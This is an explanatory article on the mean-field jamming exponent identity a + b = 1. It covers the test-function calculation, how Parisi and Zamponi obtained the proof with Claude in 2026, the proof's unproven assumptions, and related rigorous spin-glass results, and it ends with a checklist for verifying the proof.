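This is correct but useless. The terms containing t cancel, but the step function H remains, and none of the integrals is N or D. The terms with J' only half cancel, because (J')² has the coefficient c²/4 in the equation for J, while the force term in the equation for p1 has c²/2. Differentiating the equation for J doubles the c²/4, which is one reason f works better than J.

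With f(1 − f), the calculation produces seven terms, four of which cancel in pairs. Someone who tries this function without a reason sees little sign that it will work until the end. The choice is much easier to understand for someone who has noticed that the equations for f and p1 have the same drift.

This shared drift directly links p1 and J, though probably not in the way Parisi and Zamponi had in mind. It connects the equations for p1 and J but gives no formula for one function in terms of the other. Even at the correct c, (f')² and 2f²(1 − f) are different functions of t, and the first is much larger than the second at large positive t. Only their integrals weighted by p1 are equal, so comparing the functions point by point would not have revealed the identity.

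### A shorter calculation in the perceptron variables

The cancellations explain less if we look at the equations for the perceptron, which the group published in 2017. Franz and colleagues use a function M(t) in place of J, with a different unit for t. It satisfies

M − tM' = M'' + 2kM(1 − M'), where k = (κ − 1)/κ.

The step function is absent, and f is simply the slope M'. Differentiating once gives the equation for f:

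f'' = (2kM − t)f' − 2kf(1 − f).

In the sphere variables, this takes two differentiations and a separate check at t = 0. The equation for p1 becomes

p1'' = (2a/κ)p1 + tp1' − 2k(p1M)'.

The drift 2kM − t is now easy to recognise in both equations. Multiplying the second by f(1 − f) and integrating by parts leads to

κ(D − 2kN) = (1 − κ/2 − a)K.

In these variables, the condition that fixes κ is D = 2kN, so a = 1 − κ/2, or equivalently a + b = 1. The algebra fits on half a page. The paper in which Franz and colleagues said they wanted a direct proof already contained all three ingredients, within a few pages of each other.

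The printed formulas may have helped to hide the connection, though this is a guess. The misprint in the 2017 condition for κ, 1 + M' instead of 1 − M', reappears in Urbani's 2018 lecture notes. The wrong sign hides the combination f²(1 − f). The group's calculation must have used the right sign, because its value of κ is correct. In the 2014 paper, Charbonneau and colleagues wrote the same condition without a separate symbol for f, spelling out the step function and J'' in every bracket, so it takes a moment to see that two of the brackets add up to 1.

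### A method the group already used

Parisi and Zamponi say that they had not tried this approach. But they and their co-authors had used a close relative of it for other purposes. In 2014, Charbonneau and colleagues derived the condition on c by differentiating two averages over pairs of spheres along the flow and integrating by parts. Franz and colleagues later did the same with a third one for the perceptron, to calculate the pressure. A fourth gives the identity:

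| Quantity averaged over pairs | Where the group differentiated it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Squared force, (L')² | 2014 paper | the replicon is zero |
| Squared stiffness fraction, F² | 2014 paper | D = 2N near jamming |
| Force, L' | 2017 perceptron paper | the average is the same at every level |
| Stiffness fraction, F | in neither derivation | a + b = 1, with the help of the first result |

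The last calculation is no harder than the others, and it is easier than the one for F², which leaves an extra term with (F')². So the group had the technique but did not apply it once more.

There are two plausible reasons nobody tried the average of F. First, the closure, the equation that determines γ(y), contains the square of the force. Differentiating it gives another square, so the average of F itself never appears. Second, this average looks uninformative. Near jamming, F is 0 or 1 for nearly all pairs, so the averages of F and F² both give the number of contacts, which the theory already provided. The identity comes from the rate at which the small difference between these averages vanishes, and a physicist interested in the leading behaviour would normally drop that difference.

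### Little urgency and few readers

The numerical evidence also made a proof less urgent. By 2014, the group had five matching digits and an independent prediction from Wyart, and could use the relation freely. Zamponi's list of perspectives at the end of the 2015 Kyoto talk included soft modes, aging and quantum glasses, but not the missing proof. In the 2018 lecture notes, Urbani states that the relation holds within numerical precision and then presents Wyart's mechanical argument for it. The section does not mention the indirect argument that Urbani had co-authored the year before.

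The group may still have spent considerable time on the problem. Zamponi remembers years of searching, and a talk for a general audience of physicists would not normally list unproved identities. Occasional attempts between other projects would fit both his memory and the documents. But no other result depended on the proof, and Franz and colleagues used the relation in their formulas without one.

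Zamponi also told Live Science that a pure mathematician who worked full time on such equations might have found the solution. This seems right, because test functions and maximum principles are everyday tools in the study of differential equations, and a specialist might well have recognised the Fisher-KPP equation at once.

But a specialist would have had to come across the problem first. It appeared as a remark in a paper of more than fifty pages. Charbonneau and colleagues warned that the technical part of the paper required familiarity with spin glasses, their application to structural glasses and jamming, and the two previous papers in the series. The problem can be stated with only two differential equations and one integral condition, but readers had to extract these from the physics and put them together. None of the authors' accounts mentions showing the problem to a mathematician.

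## How the proof was obtained with Claude in 2026

Parisi had the idea of asking an AI model for specialist help, and he and Zamponi chose Claude, a large language model developed by the US company Anthropic, for its ability in coding and mathematical reasoning. According to Live Science, Parisi was stuck and hoped for a fresh perspective. Avico (2026), in *Due fisici e un'intelligenza artificiale hanno risolto un problema matematico decennale*, reports that the two physicists saw the old problem as an ideal test for the new AI models. Both accounts can be true, and the second would explain why they began with a calculation whose result they already knew.

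### Why this problem suited an AI model

According to Physics World, the problem was chosen because it had a clear conjecture and a known numerical answer, and lacked only a proof. It also fits on a page. The task is to show that a + b = 1, given two differential equations and an integral condition, and it requires no knowledge of spheres or replicas. Charbonneau and colleagues had already derived the scaling equations from the entropy of the spheres in the 2014 paper. Parisi and Zamponi took that derivation as given, so Claude did not have to repeat it.

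The physicists could catch mistakes more easily because they already knew the numbers. If Claude had copied an equation with a wrong sign, its program would most likely have found a value of c other than 0.41574.

A proof would probably also be quick to check, because the algebra is short and Parisi and Zamponi knew every symbol in it. Language models can produce convincing but wrong arguments, so a problem whose solution took months to verify would have been a poor choice.

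### First the numbers, then the proof

Parisi and Zamponi did not ask for a proof straight away. They first had Claude study the equations numerically and write a program in C++, a language often used for heavy calculations, to repeat what the group had done a decade earlier. Parisi and Zamponi give the purpose as a high-precision check of the conjecture. This was already a serious task, given how sensitive the equations are to small errors. Claude reproduced the 2014 results. (The 2026 paper prints only the five digits already known, so it gives no idea how much further the new program went.)

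They asked for a proof only at the end. Zamponi recalled to Physics World that they simply asked why a + b = 1, if that was true.

This order may have helped, although Parisi and Zamponi do not say so. By the time Claude started on the proof, the conversation contained a version of the equations that gave the right numbers, so a misreading was unlikely. There was also a working program that could test any identity that came up.

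The whole conversation contains 40 prompts. Live Science correctly reports that it took 40 prompts to get a publishable solution, but this is easy to misread as 40 attempts at a proof. The first part of the conversation was about the numerical work, so the proof must have taken fewer than 40. Parisi and Zamponi do not say how many prompts went to each task.

Parisi and Zamponi used two versions of Claude. They write that Opus 4.7, from Anthropic's line of larger models, "essentially derived the proof by itself, with minimal supervision from us". They used Sonnet 4.6, from a smaller and cheaper line, to refine some minor steps, which they do not identify.

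### Errors, corrections and cuts

Parisi sent Claude's output to Zamponi as a file in LaTeX, the format physicists and mathematicians use to typeset papers. Zamponi was travelling and read it on an aeroplane. He told Live Science that the core idea was immediately and clearly correct, and that this moment changed his view of what models like Claude can do in theoretical physics.

The first version also contained errors, and the accounts disagree about how serious they were. Parisi and Zamponi mention "some inconsistencies", and Physics World describes minor mathematical errors that took several rounds of refinement. Lee reports a lot of errors in an otherwise promising approach. The milder description deserves more weight because it comes from the people who checked the proof. But none of these accounts identifies a particular error, so it is hard to judge whether the early version was a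 nearly finished proof or a good idea with gaps in the argument.

Accounts differ on who repaired the argument. In Lee's account, the physicists took up Claude's idea and pursued it to a solution. Parisi and Zamponi say they pointed out the inconsistencies, which the model corrected by itself. Pointing them out was a real contribution, since finding an error in a proof can take as much understanding as fixing it, but by their account they did not have to complete the mathematics themselves.

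Parisi and Zamponi then asked Claude to write up the proof, which it did in the style of a mathematics paper. They checked the draft, edited it for accuracy and readability, and removed parts they considered obscure and unnecessary for the proof. The published version keeps this style, with thirteen numbered lemmas, propositions, theorems and remarks.

The final paper includes one failed approach, in a short subsection on why the argument for f ≤ 1 doesn't work for f ≥ 0. The subsection may be left over from an attempt by Claude, or it may be meant to warn readers who would try the same thing.

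### Publication and the record of the conversation

Parisi and Zamponi posted the preprint on 2 June 2026. The *Journal of Statistical Mechanics: Theory and Experiment* published it on 1 July as article 073301.

The two physicists posted their full conversations with the models on Zenodo, an open archive for research data (DOI 10.5281/zenodo.20478427). Zamponi told Physics World that they consider transparency essential to using these tools responsibly. He thinks that if an AI sparks a genuinely new idea, its "thought processes" should be public. He also worried that language models encourage poor, pseudo-scientific papers, which strain peer review, and said that researchers urgently need ways to filter them.

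A published conversation lets readers check claims about who contributed what, though it does not solve that problem. Readers can see which prompts concerned the proof, whether any of them hinted at a test function, and what the physicists objected to in the early version. The conversation is weaker evidence about the model's "thought processes", because it records only what the model wrote, and the calculations behind those words may have worked quite differently from the written explanation.

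### Who deserves the credit

Parisi and Zamponi are the paper's only authors. They name Claude in the abstract and describe its role in the introduction. In the acknowledgements, they thank the three physicists with whom they wrote the 2014 paper. Avico, however, counts Claude as the third member of a trio.

Both physicists credit Claude with the central idea. Zamponi told Physics World that the "core intuition" was Claude's, and he told Live Science that he and Parisi could not see the way forward but Claude could. They also write in their paper that they had never tried the test function approach, which supports this account.

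Parisi put more emphasis on guidance in the Italian press. Zazoom's *Giorgio Parisi risolve un rompicapo fisico decennale con l'intelligenza artificiale* (2026) reproduces a report on his interview with *La Repubblica*, with a headline quoting him as saying that the AI had the idea but he steered it. A headline in *Il Fatto Quotidiano*, also listed by Zazoom, quotes an unnamed speaker as saying, more strongly, that Claude would never have got there without days of instruction and guidance. *La Repubblica*'s own summary describes a discussion in which the two sides exchanged ideas and corrected each other.

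Days of guidance are hard to reconcile with "minimal supervision" unless the two phrases refer to different parts of the work. Parisi chose the problem, and the physicists supplied the equations and had Claude reproduce the numbers before they asked for a proof. This guidance could easily have taken days. Supervision may still have been minimal once Claude was working on the proof. Bucci (2026), in *L'AI dimostra un teorema. Ma è il matematico a spiegare perché funziona*, reads the preprint similarly, placing the guidance in the numerical phase.

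Parisi and Zamponi report no test of whether Claude would have found the proof without this preparation, such as giving the same model only the equations and the request in several fresh conversations. Any claim about whether Claude would have succeeded alone is therefore a guess.

Bucci, who writes a science column for the newspaper *Il Foglio*, focuses more on why a language model can find new mathematics. The model uses regularities in its training data to generate a probable continuation of a sequence of symbols. This produces plausible sentences in ordinary language, and changes of variable, intermediate lemmas and choices of test functions in mathematics. When a new problem resembles familiar ones, a plausible continuation can be a step that nobody has tried in that setting. Mathematicians can then check the result with increasing strictness, eventually line by line under formal rules,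 so a plausible argument can become a proof. Bucci concludes that language models are surprisingly well suited to the exploratory phase of mathematics.

This fits the jamming proof well, since its tools were standard and only their use on these equations was new. Zamponi similarly described the benefit as instant access to mathematical training outside the group's usual field. He considers it moot whether Claude matched patterns from the literature or did something closer to creative work, though he says the experience has made him reconsider what he means by reasoning and intuition.

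According to Bucci's headline, the AI proves a theorem, but the mathematician explains why it works. Humans certainly explained why the identity mattered, since the physicists had connected it to Wyart's mechanical relations in 2014, long before Claude was involved. The published explanation of why this particular test function works is less complete. Parisi and Zamponi call its choice the crucial idea and show that the unwanted terms cancel, but they do not point out that the terms cancel because f and p1 have the same drift. And since Claude wrote the first draft, readers cannot tell from the published text alone which explanations came from the model and which from its editors.

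Zamponi has since divided the work with AI very differently on another problem, the random sequential addition of hard hyperspheres, in which spheres are added one by one at random positions, and never moved, until no more fit. He told Live Science that the AI greatly speeds up writing and optimising code for this problem, but that he has had to supply most of the ideas himself.

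## What the proof assumes and how to check it

Parisi and Zamponi proved a theorem about two functions of one variable, J and p1. Let c lie between 0 and 1, and let b = (1 + c)/2. The theorem has three conditions:

- J solves its equation with the limits 1 and 0, and f stays between 0 and 1.
- p1 is positive and, for some number a, solves its equation with the right power laws at both ends.
- D = 2N.

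If all three hold, then a + b = 1.

The theorem does not refer to spheres. To apply it to spheres, Parisi and Zamponi rely on the 2014 paper for the equations for J and p1, the relation b = (1 + c)/2 and the condition D = 2N. They also assume that the fullRSB solution exists, is unique and takes the scaling form near jamming. If one of these assumptions were false, the theorem would still be true, but it might not describe packings.

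Suitable functions J and p1 almost certainly exist, since computers find them easily. A computer-assisted proof could probably settle the matter by enclosing J and p1 between strict bounds over a small range of c around 0.41574. If D and N vary continuously with c, and D is larger than 2N at one end of the range and smaller at the other, then D = 2N for some c in between. Other values of c could also satisfy D = 2N, but a + b would equal 1 at any of them where the other conditions hold.

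### The replica derivation

Charbonneau and colleagues calculated the entropy of m coupled copies for whole numbers m, then continued the formula to m below 1, where it describes the glass near jamming. No theorem guarantees that this step is correct for spheres. It also makes the correct table of distances harder to identify, because the table maximises the entropy for whole m above 1 but is a saddle point, neither a maximum nor a minimum, for m below 1.

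The evidence for the derivation is indirect. The derivation predicts the right number of contacts, and its exponents agree with simulations. If it were wrong, a + b = 1 would still be true of the differential equations but would explain nothing about spheres. A rigorous version would have to obtain the entropy of the glass states without replicas.

Real packings also form out of equilibrium, and the calculation does not follow the motion of the spheres. Charbonneau and colleagues assumed that fullRSB would be present in whatever state the spheres reach, because it seems to characterise all glasses at high enough pressure. They called the out-of-equilibrium dynamics the most important point for future work.

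### A continuous hierarchy

The derivation of D = 2N fails for a finite number of levels. It would also fail if γ(y) had flat stretches at arbitrarily large y.

The main evidence for a continuous γ is the numerical solution with up to 100 levels. Charbonneau and colleagues also expanded analytically around the 1RSB solution near the Gardner line. They found that a solution with more levels branches off only where m is below about 0.414, which corresponds to a scaled density above 5.84. This range includes the part of the line that approaches m = 0, the jamming limit. However, this close to the line, calculations with two levels and with infinitely many give the same result, so the expansion cannot distinguish between them.

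A proof would have to show that the equations have exactly one solution and that its hierarchy has no gaps.

### The scaling form near jamming

The equations for J and p1 follow from the flow equations only if γ approaches a power law at large y. If γ instead oscillated around a power law, say once for every tenfold increase in y, no single c would describe it, and y would not drop out of the equations. The direct numerical solution shows no such oscillation up to y = 10,000.

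If one rescales h as y grows and treats log y as time, the scaling form becomes a fixed point. A proof would have to show that the true solution approaches this point. This is difficult because γ is unknown and depends on two flows that run in opposite directions.

Part of the result holds without the scaling form. S, which measures how many pairs of spheres are borderline between touching and apart, would still be proportional to γ without power laws, though there would then be no a, b and c to relate.

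### The limit of F

To show that K is positive, Parisi and Zamponi use the fact that F(y,h) stays between 0 and 1 and assume that F approaches f(t) at large y. They say they have not proved this convergence. Without it, their argument would not rule out the solutions for J in which f becomes negative, but the algebraic relation between K, N and D would be unaffected. The evidence for convergence is again numerical. The rescaled ĵ approaches the J found by shooting, whose f lies between 0 and 1.

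A shorter proof of the bounds on F leaves a smaller gap. F ≥ 0 means that L is a concave function of h (it never curves upwards). At the innermost level, L is proportional to the logarithm of a probability and is concave. Each further level raises a function to a power and averages it over a bell curve. If the function's logarithm is concave, it stays concave under both operations, the second by a theorem of András Prékopa, so L remains concave.

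The bound F ≤ 1 means that L + h²/(2γ) is convex. This convexity also carries over from level to level, because a sum of functions with convex logarithms has a convex logarithm.

This argument works for any number of levels and needs no maximum principle. Pointwise limits preserve concavity and convexity, so the proof only needs the rescaled L to converge pointwise to the function built from J, without separate control of L's second derivative.

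### What is rigorous in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model

Mathematicians took several decades to make Parisi's solution of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model rigorous. Francesco Guerra proved that Parisi's formula bounds the free energy from one side, and Michel Talagrand proved the matching bound in a paper published in 2006. Dmitry Panchenko extended the formula to models in which larger groups of spins interact. He also proved that if the overlaps between states satisfy certain identities, they must be arranged like a family tree.

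The rigorous theory replaces the function q(x) with a probability distribution of overlaps, called the Parisi measure. A single possible overlap means replica symmetry, two mean 1RSB, and a continuous interval means fullRSB. Antonio Auffinger and Wei-Kuo Chen proved that exactly one distribution minimises Parisi's formula.

Parisi and Zamponi write that the work of Talagrand and Panchenko rigorously establishes that the solution exists in this model. That work does not show that the hierarchy is continuous. Until recently, mathematicians had proved continuity only for temperatures just below the transition. In *Full Replica Symmetry Breaking in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick Model*, Lopatto (2026) proved it for every temperature below the transition when there is no magnetic field. The overlaps fill an interval from 0 to some largest value, with a smooth density below that value and more than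 41% of the probability exactly at it.

The main difficulty was excluding gaps. If no overlaps occurred between q1 and q2, a certain function Γ(q) would equal q at both edges, so its slope would average 1 between them. Stability requires the slope to be at most 1 at each edge. Lopatto shows that the slope inside a gap can only fall and then rise, so it would be below 1 there and could not average 1.

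Where overlaps occur, the slope of Γ is exactly 1, which is the rigorous form of marginal stability in this model. Differentiating this condition gives a formula for x as a ratio of two averages. It is the counterpart of the relation that becomes D = 2N for spheres.

*Parisi Measure of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick Model with External Field* (Lopatto, 2026) extended the result to any positive magnetic field, where the overlaps either take a single value or fill a single interval. Large language models helped with both papers. In the second, they ran a great many numerical experiments to find the quantities and inequalities the proof needed.

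The instability of 1RSB for spheres is not enough to prove fullRSB, in which the hierarchy is continuous. *Replica Symmetry Breaking at Arbitrary Depth* (Aronow and Lopatto, 2026) constructs spin-glass models with exactly k levels for every whole number k. The number of levels in these models does not change when the interaction strengths change slightly.

Results for models closer to the sphere problem are more encouraging. Aronow and Lopatto recount that Zhou proved the Gardner transition exists in models where spins interact in groups of a fixed size, the kind Gardner studied. Auffinger, Chen and Zeng proved that in the zero-temperature limit, which resembles jamming, the overlaps take infinitely many values in a broad family of models. H.-B. Chen has since proved that the overlaps fill the whole range from 0 to 1 for the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model.

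| Result | Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model | Spheres in infinite dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Formula for the free energy or entropy | proved | derived with replicas |
| Only one solution | proved | assumed |
| No gaps in the hierarchy | proved | supported by numerical solutions |
| Marginal stability | proved | follows if the hierarchy is continuous |
| Limit of zero temperature or jamming | overlaps fill the whole range | power laws assumed and checked numerically |

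For spheres, the entropy formula may be the hardest part to prove. Guerra's method gradually replaces the random couplings of a spin glass with simpler ones, but identical spheres have none. The perceptron might be an easier starting point, because its patterns are random and it leads to the same scaling equations.

Mathematicians could also set the entropy formula aside and study only the fullRSB equations. Proving that these equations have a unique, continuous solution with the assumed scaling would make a + b = 1 a theorem about the full equations, but it would not prove that the equations describe spheres.

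### A checklist for readers

Claude's first version of the proof contained errors, so the final version is worth checking independently. A reader can do most of this with pen and paper and a short program.

1. Test the cancellations with arbitrary numbers. Take c = 0.5, b = 0.75, a = 0.4, t = 1, f = 0.3, f' = −0.2 and J' = −0.4. The equation for f gives (c/2)f'' = 0.055. With ξ = f(1 − f), the expression that multiplies p1 in the integral is then 0.0115. The simplified expression, (b − a − c)f(1 − f) + 2cf²(1 − f) − c(f')², is also 0.0115. The numbers need not come from a real solution. A second test with negative t checks the case H = 1.

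2. Derive the equation for f from the equation for J, since the first test takes it for granted, and confirm that f, f' and f'' are continuous at t = 0.

3. Solve for J and p1 at a wrong value of c. At the correct value, both sides of c(D − 2N) = (1 − a − b)K are zero, so a mistaken factor would go unnoticed. At c = 0.5 the toy model with J = 0 gives a + b = 1.139, and the real sum should be slightly lower. D should therefore be smaller than 2N, by a little less than 0.28K.

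4. Plot f to make sure that the program has not found one of the extra solutions for J, whose f drops below 0. Those solutions are useful for another test, because the relation in step 3 should hold for them too.

5. Compare S with γ in a direct solution of the whole hierarchy. Their ratio should be nearly constant, apart from errors due to the finite number of levels and the cutoff in y. In the scaling regime the ratio goes as y^(a+b−1). If the sum were 1.01, the ratio would rise by about 5% between y = 100 and y = 10,000. Unlike the plots in the 2014 paper, this test does not use exponents calculated beforehand.

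6. Compare the preprint with the journal version. Equation 29 of the preprint defines F as −f̃'' and then as θ(−h) − γf̃'', where f̃ stands for γL. The last symbol should be ĵ'', as in the paper's introduction and in the proof that follows the equation. This appears to be a misprint and does not affect the argument.

In the last theorem of the preprint, f also goes monotonically from 1 to 0, which Parisi and Zamponi do not prove. The theorem needs only continuity, and monotonicity follows from the equation for f once f lies strictly between 0 and 1.

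As of early December 2026, there appears to be no later paper that checks, shortens or extends the proof.

### Dimension and the converse question

Even if mathematicians proved every assumption, the result would apply only in infinite dimension. Simulations suggest the same exponents hold in two and three dimensions, but the proof does not explain why. There is no exact solution in those dimensions from which a similar proof could start.

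Parisi and Zamponi say their result shows the equivalence of phase-space and mechanical marginal stability within the infinite-dimensional theory. "Equivalence" is too strong, as their list of open problems shows. They derive the mechanical relations between the exponents from the fullRSB solution, but do not derive fullRSB from mechanical stability.

A limited converse holds inside the scaling equations. Since c(D − 2N) = (1 − a − b)K and K is positive, a + b = 1 implies D = 2N. Given the equations for J and p1, the mechanical relations therefore imply the condition that fixes c, but those equations already assume a continuous hierarchy. D = 2N is also weaker than a zero replicon, because it makes the integral in the replicon condition independent of y to leading order without fixing the integral's value.

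Proving the full converse would mean starting from a network of contacts that is only just stable and showing that copies of the system form a continuous hierarchy. The relations between the exponents are not enough. For example, α = 3/7, θ = 1/3 and κ = 1.4 satisfy both relations, but they correspond to c = 0.4, where D ≠ 2N. Isostaticity is not enough either, because the convex variant of the perceptron that Franz and Parisi studied is isostatic but has no hierarchy. A proof would need some further property of the packings, and Parisi and Zamponi do not suggest one.
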